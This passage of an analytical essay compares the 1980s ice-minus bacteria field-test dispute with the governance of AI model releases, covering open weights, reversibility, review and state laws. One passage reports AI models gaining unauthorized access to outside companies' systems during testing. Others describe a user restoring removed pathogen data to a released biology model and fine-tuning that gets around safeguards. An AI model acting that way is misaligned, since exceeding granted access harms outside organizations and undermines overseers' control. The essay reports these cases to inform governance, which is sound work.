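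Miller's comparison with snowmaking is weaker. He points out that ski resorts blow vast quantities of ice-plus bacteria into the air without regulation. AGS sold them this product, under the name Snomax, while fighting for permission to test Frostban. But *The study of atmospheric ice-nucleating particles via microfluidically generated droplets* notes that Snomax consists of dead, freeze-dried bacteria. They can still start ice, but they cannot multiply, and the ice-minus dispute was about multiplication.

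A larger problem for Miller's explanation is that natural ice-minus bacteria did reach the market. Lindow concluded that the engineered strains did not protect plants substantially better than natural ones, and a natural strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* called Frostban B was later registered for use on pears, according to EBSCO. UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, describes a natural strain from a pear tree in Healdsburg, California, which growers can buy as Blightban A506. Farmers therefore did have a bacterial frost treatment, although Miller implies they did not. These products also had to be registered as pesticides, so pesticide law did not in itself keep such treatments off the market.

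Demand and performance were also uncertain. Growers at Tulelake told reporters that frost was not a severe problem for them and that spraying water protected their crops well enough. Bacteria also do not always start the freezing. *The Role of Ice Nucleation Active Bacteria in Frost Damage*, a thesis on early potatoes, found that water on the leaves started ice at warmer temperatures than *P. syringae* did, and concluded that managing leaf wetness was a more promising way to protect the crop. So even a perfect ice-minus spray might do little on a wet night. AGS was also financially fragile. Its auditors had questioned whether it could survive after its 1984 results, more than a year before the trouble in Monterey.

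Regulation probably influenced which strain companies developed, because it made the engineered one more expensive to test. But the extra expense mattered so much because the engineered strain had little advantage over the natural bacteria. If it had protected crops far better, AGS or a larger company would have had a strong reason to pay for the additional trials.

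## How far does the case carry over to the release of AI systems?

Writers on AI governance often borrow precedents from biotechnology, but hardly any seem to have used ice-minus. Many cite the Asilomar conference. Rogers (2023), in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, compared the 1974 letter that led to the conference with the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Rogers noted that in both debates a fairly specific worry among researchers soon stood for a range of political and even spiritual ones. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* uses geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for useful case studies, and their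 list includes the EPA. The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* opens by citing Rifkin, though for a warning he wrote after the cloning of Dolly rather than for the lawsuits.

Genetically modified crops are another common choice of precedent. The subtitle of *Genetically Modified Organisms* calls their history "a precautionary tale for AI governance." The case appeals to people who want to slow AI down because opponents of these crops largely won in Europe. In the mid-1980s most Europeans knew little about the technology. Opinion turned against it after 1996, when modified crops arrived in Europe during the scare over mad cow disease. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. From 1997 several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets stopped selling modified foods,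 and in June 1999 five countries refused to approve any more crops. The result was a de facto moratorium that lasted several years. In 2018 European farmers still grew less than 0.1 million hectares of modified crops, against more than 70 million in the United States.

Europe is the better case for studying whether protest can stop a technology, because shoppers, retailers and governments supported the halt there. The ice-minus dispute bears on the narrower question of what happens when outsiders use the law to demand a proper review of one release. Nobody seems to have argued from the dispute at length, so the two arguments below are reconstructions, not the work of any particular author.

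### Two opposed lessons

Someone who favors review could argue that the delay to the ice-minus test was justified. The Foundation, a small group, never had to prove that ice-minus was dangerous, only that NIH had not examined the risks properly. The scientists who wanted to spray the bacteria were best placed to do that work. Lindow's team ran dozens of safety experiments before the Tulelake test, first for NIH and later for the EPA, according to Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014). The test then went ahead. Delaying a step to learn more about its risks is reasonable when the step may be irreversible and the benefit can wait. The same reasoning ought to apply with more force to AI if the stakes are higher. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, thinks that if transformative AI is possible, the case for "radical efforts to preserve optionality" is overwhelmingly strong.

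Someone who distrusts procedure could draw the opposite lesson from the same events. In *The Nonsense About Frostban*, the biochemist Thomas Jukes called the experiment "perfectly safe" because it removed one gene from a common bacterium. The field tests gave no reason to disagree, yet the engineered product never reached farmers. Each request for more data looked reasonable by itself, and no official had to answer for crops lost to frost in the meantime. According to AI Impacts, regulators are generally blamed for approving something that goes badly but not for failing to approve something good. It also found that opponents of geoengineering experiments say nobody has shown the technique to be safe, when the evidence is missing because opponents have blocked even small experiments.

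*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws written for a single technology entrench incumbents and suppress experimentation, and that the general tools of the common law can already do what such laws are meant to do. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, points to a long record of failed apocalyptic predictions and prefers trial and error to foresight.

The ice-minus story does not fully support either lesson. The safety experiments mostly confirmed what the scientists had said at the start, so review produced knowledge, but there is no sign that it averted any harm. The product failed largely because natural bacteria protected plants about as well, and regulation did not end the whole field. Farmers in the United States now use engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres, according to the bioscientist Jonathan Silberg in Rice University's *Biotechnology governance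 entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. However, Caltech's *Policy Recommendations for the Regulation of Engineered Microbes for Environmental Release* (2024) found that developers still carry a large regulatory burden that may be out of proportion to the risk. It also warned that some products may fall into gaps between agencies and escape regulation.

Bailey's preference for trial and error depends on being able to recover from the errors. How far recovery is possible with AI varies with the kind of release.

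### What counts as release, and can anyone undo it?

A developer can keep a new model for internal use, sell access through a website or programming interface while keeping the parameters on its own servers, or publish the parameters. Publishing them is called an open-weight release, and it lets anyone download, run and alter the model.

Open-weight release is the closest match to spraying a field. Access through a service has no real counterpart in the ice-minus case, because Lindow could not have let farmers use the bacteria while keeping every cell in Berkeley. An AI company can let customers use a model without giving them a copy. It can then watch how they use it, tighten the safeguards, shut out an abusive user or withdraw the model. Some harm may be permanent by then, but the company still controls the model.

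Recent incidents make it doubtful that using an AI system internally is equivalent to working in a sealed laboratory. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during testing, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies, also during testing. These models affected the outside world before anyone decided to release them. Marken writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking behind the 1975 Asilomar meeting fundamentally equated physical containment with safety. Keeping an AI system in-house may not make it safe, and a review that begins only at release would come too late for cases like these.

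Releasing open weights looks harder to reverse than releasing ice-minus, which died off quickly in soil and which Lindow's team could clear from its plot. A copy of a model on a hard drive will work as well in ten years as it does today. Unlike bacteria, a model file normally spreads only when people copy it, and they need suitable computers to run it. But many people copy popular models, so this difference reduces the concern only slightly.

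People can also change a model after its release. Evo 2 is an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers tried to make open publication safer by leaving the sequences of known human viral pathogens out of the training data. Rice University reports that within a month of publication, a user had put the pathogen data back and posted the altered model on GitHub.

The Berkeley scientists cut their test sites from six to one, and that change held because they controlled the field and could keep the test small. A company that offers a model through a service can similarly start with a few trusted customers. Developers who release a model's weights openly cannot limit the release this way, because a single download is enough to start unlimited copying. Other people may also be able to restore whatever the developers left out.

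### Baselines and measurement

Jukes could call ice-minus safe with some confidence because its parent strain was already everywhere. Lindow could grow the two strains side by side and see whether the gene deletion had made any difference. A frontier model has no naturally occurring parent to test it against. The closest substitute is to compare it with tools that people already have, such as search engines and older models, to see how much extra harm it would make possible.

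Comparing a new release with what already exists is sensible, but it can mislead when the baseline changes. Ice-plus bacteria stayed much the same from season to season, whereas every open-weight release raises the baseline for the next. A developer could truthfully report that each model adds little to the danger while the total grows a good deal. The feared loss of rainfall raised a similar problem, since no single plot could cause it. The cases also differ because the scientists had removed an ability from their bacterium, while AI developers are usually trying to add abilities.

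The hazards of ice-minus were also easier to test by experiment than those of AI systems. Reviewers wanted to know whether the bacteria would survive, travel and outcompete their relatives, and Lindow could count cells on leaves to find out. Some AI hazards can be tested in a similar way, for example by checking whether a model can break into a practice network. It is much harder to find out what the model will be able to do after thousands of strangers have worked on it.

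*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which a company plans to publish the weights of a powerful system after its tests show that the safeguards are sufficient. Some of its scientists object that they cannot rule out later advances in prompting or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that would get around the safeguards and unlock dangerous capabilities. The executives side with the less worried scientists and publish the weights. The company did test the model, but the results describe it as it was on the day of testing, and people will go on finding new ways to use it.

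Ice-minus could also have changed after release, since bacteria evolve and exchange genes. *Genetically Modified Microorganisms* lists the transfer of engineered genes to native species as a risk. But nobody was likely to try to turn a frost treatment into a weapon. The Asilomar conference deliberately separated accidents from intentional misuse, as the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) recounts, and the ice-minus dispute was almost entirely about accidents. With AI, misuse is one of the main fears. Researchers can measure how far the wind carries bacteria by sampling around a potato plot, but they have no comparable way to measure what a determined person will try to do with an AI system.

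The case for review is harder to apply to AI systems, though not impossible. NIH could have met the court's demand for a serious look at dispersal with a few good experiments. An AI developer who faces an equally reasonable demand may do honest work and still be unable to meet it. Review could then become a formality that every model passes, or it could block every model, as the critic of procedure predicts.

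### How much does waiting cost?

AGS had investors to satisfy, but growers could manage without Frostban, and no government seems to have thought that national power depended on it. A judge could therefore postpone a test by a season without worrying that a rival country would spray the bacteria first.

AI developers and governments do worry about this. LawAI's proposal for getting developers to slow down is a deal with China. Commercial pressure is also stronger. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of geoengineering or nuclear power, so they would give up more profit by holding back.

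Europe's experience with modified crops shows that commercial interests do not always prevail. The industry lost the argument there even though worldwide sales of modified seed grew from roughly $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. But shoppers saw little benefit in modified food, and each government could keep a crop out of its own fields without a treaty. By contrast, a government that stops its own companies from publishing AI model weights cannot easily keep its citizens from downloading a foreign model.

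Delaying release may also slow AI less than it slowed ice-minus bacteria. Frostban could not be proven without field tests, so blocking them held back its development. AI Impacts saw the same pattern in nuclear power, where building fewer plants meant learning less about how to build them cheaply and safely. It is very uncertain whether limits on deployment would hold back dangerous AI in this way, since developers may be able to make much of their progress in-house. A lawsuit might therefore delay an open-weight release for a year while the company built a stronger model. The delay could still be worthwhile if the worry is misuse by outsiders, but it would do little about any danger from the stronger model.

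### Who must give permission?

The Foundation's lawsuit worked because Berkeley needed NIH's approval, which gave a judge a federal decision to review. Rogers points out that the NIH guidelines still bind organizations that receive federal money, while much AI research takes place in private companies. Most AI developers are therefore closer to AGS's position, which the Foundation failed to bring under NIH's rules.

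A political decision changed matters for AGS. Baskin reports that in 1984 the Reagan administration chose to require federal oversight of all outdoor tests of recombinant organisms. It did so under existing laws, partly to satisfy public concern without prompting new legislation. The EPA could then demand data from AGS, and opponents had a permit to challenge, which lawsuits alone had not achieved.

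No US law appears to require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The main laws are state laws that rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits begin only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises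 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A safety framework sets out how a company intends to judge risk in general, so it resembles the NIH guidelines more than an environmental assessment of one plot. SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. That is closer to an assessment of a single release, but the developer writes the report and no agency has to accept it before deployment. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. An outside audit improves on the RAC's review, which relied on the applicants' own account of dispersal, but a yearly audit need not coincide with a release. None of these duties creates an official approval that a court could suspend, like the one the Foundation challenged in 1983.

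*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) treats the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as one of the basic decisions in designing an AI law. Responding is often cheaper and better informed. But it suits a model that stays on a company's servers much better than one that thousands of people have downloaded, because a court can award damages for harm done with the downloaded model but cannot recover every copy.

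Companies also make voluntary promises, which they can withdraw. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in an open statement that November, The Next Web reported. Competitive pressure makes such promises hard to keep when rivals have made none. A law that requires companies to publish their frameworks can make a withdrawal easier to see, but does not forbid it.

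Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, examines the licensing model behind US drug regulation, in which a company must run experiments to a minimum standard and the government grants a license based partly or wholly on the results. Carpenter finds several reasons to think that a simple version of this model would suit frontier AI badly. Licensing would supply the missing decision point, but it would also bring back the problem that troubled Judge Sirica unless the agency had written standards for approving a release.

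### Graded levels for release

Biologists are still working on such standards. In February 2025, a summit called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology marked 50 years since the original 1975 conference, which had ended with a single agreed statement. Participants in the 2025 summit instead drafted proposals over the following months and published 27 "entreaties," each supported by at least a tenth of attendees.

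One group discussed environmental safety levels, a counterpart to laboratory biosafety levels, for organisms intended for release into soil or water. A related proposal lists properties for reviewers to consider, including possible hazards, how well anyone can measure them and how to reduce them. According to the National Academies, another proposal would separate synthetic cells that can replicate or evolve from those that cannot. In 1982, a list like this would have led the RAC to ask how ice-minus might multiply outside the plot.

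The summit also produced a version for AI models used in biology. It proposes "data access levels" that would sort models by risk, but cautions that these would not be enough without measures such as watermarking and checks on users' credentials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise recommends setting risk thresholds in advance and tying them to proportionate responses, from closer monitoring and tiered access to limits on releasing weights. Setting the thresholds in advance matters because a company that has already built a valuable model has an incentive to judge that it falls just below the threshold.

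Graded levels fit staged access through a service quite well, because the developer can gather evidence from one group of users before admitting the next, and can go back a step. They fit open weights less well. The workflow in *Genetically Modified Microorganisms* continues after release, with monitoring and a contingency plan, but a developer who has published a model's weights may not know who is running it. Most of the evidence therefore has to come before publication.

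People also disagree about who should set the levels. Blue and Hogan (2024) criticize AI initiatives that copied Asilomar's invitation-only meetings and its reliance on experts to write the rules. Before the 2025 summit ended, 49 organizations and 41 individuals had signed a statement challenging its democratic legitimacy, according to GMWatch (2025), which also signed it. The signatories wanted an open debate involving all sectors of society. The residents of Monterey County made much the same complaint about AGS in 1986.
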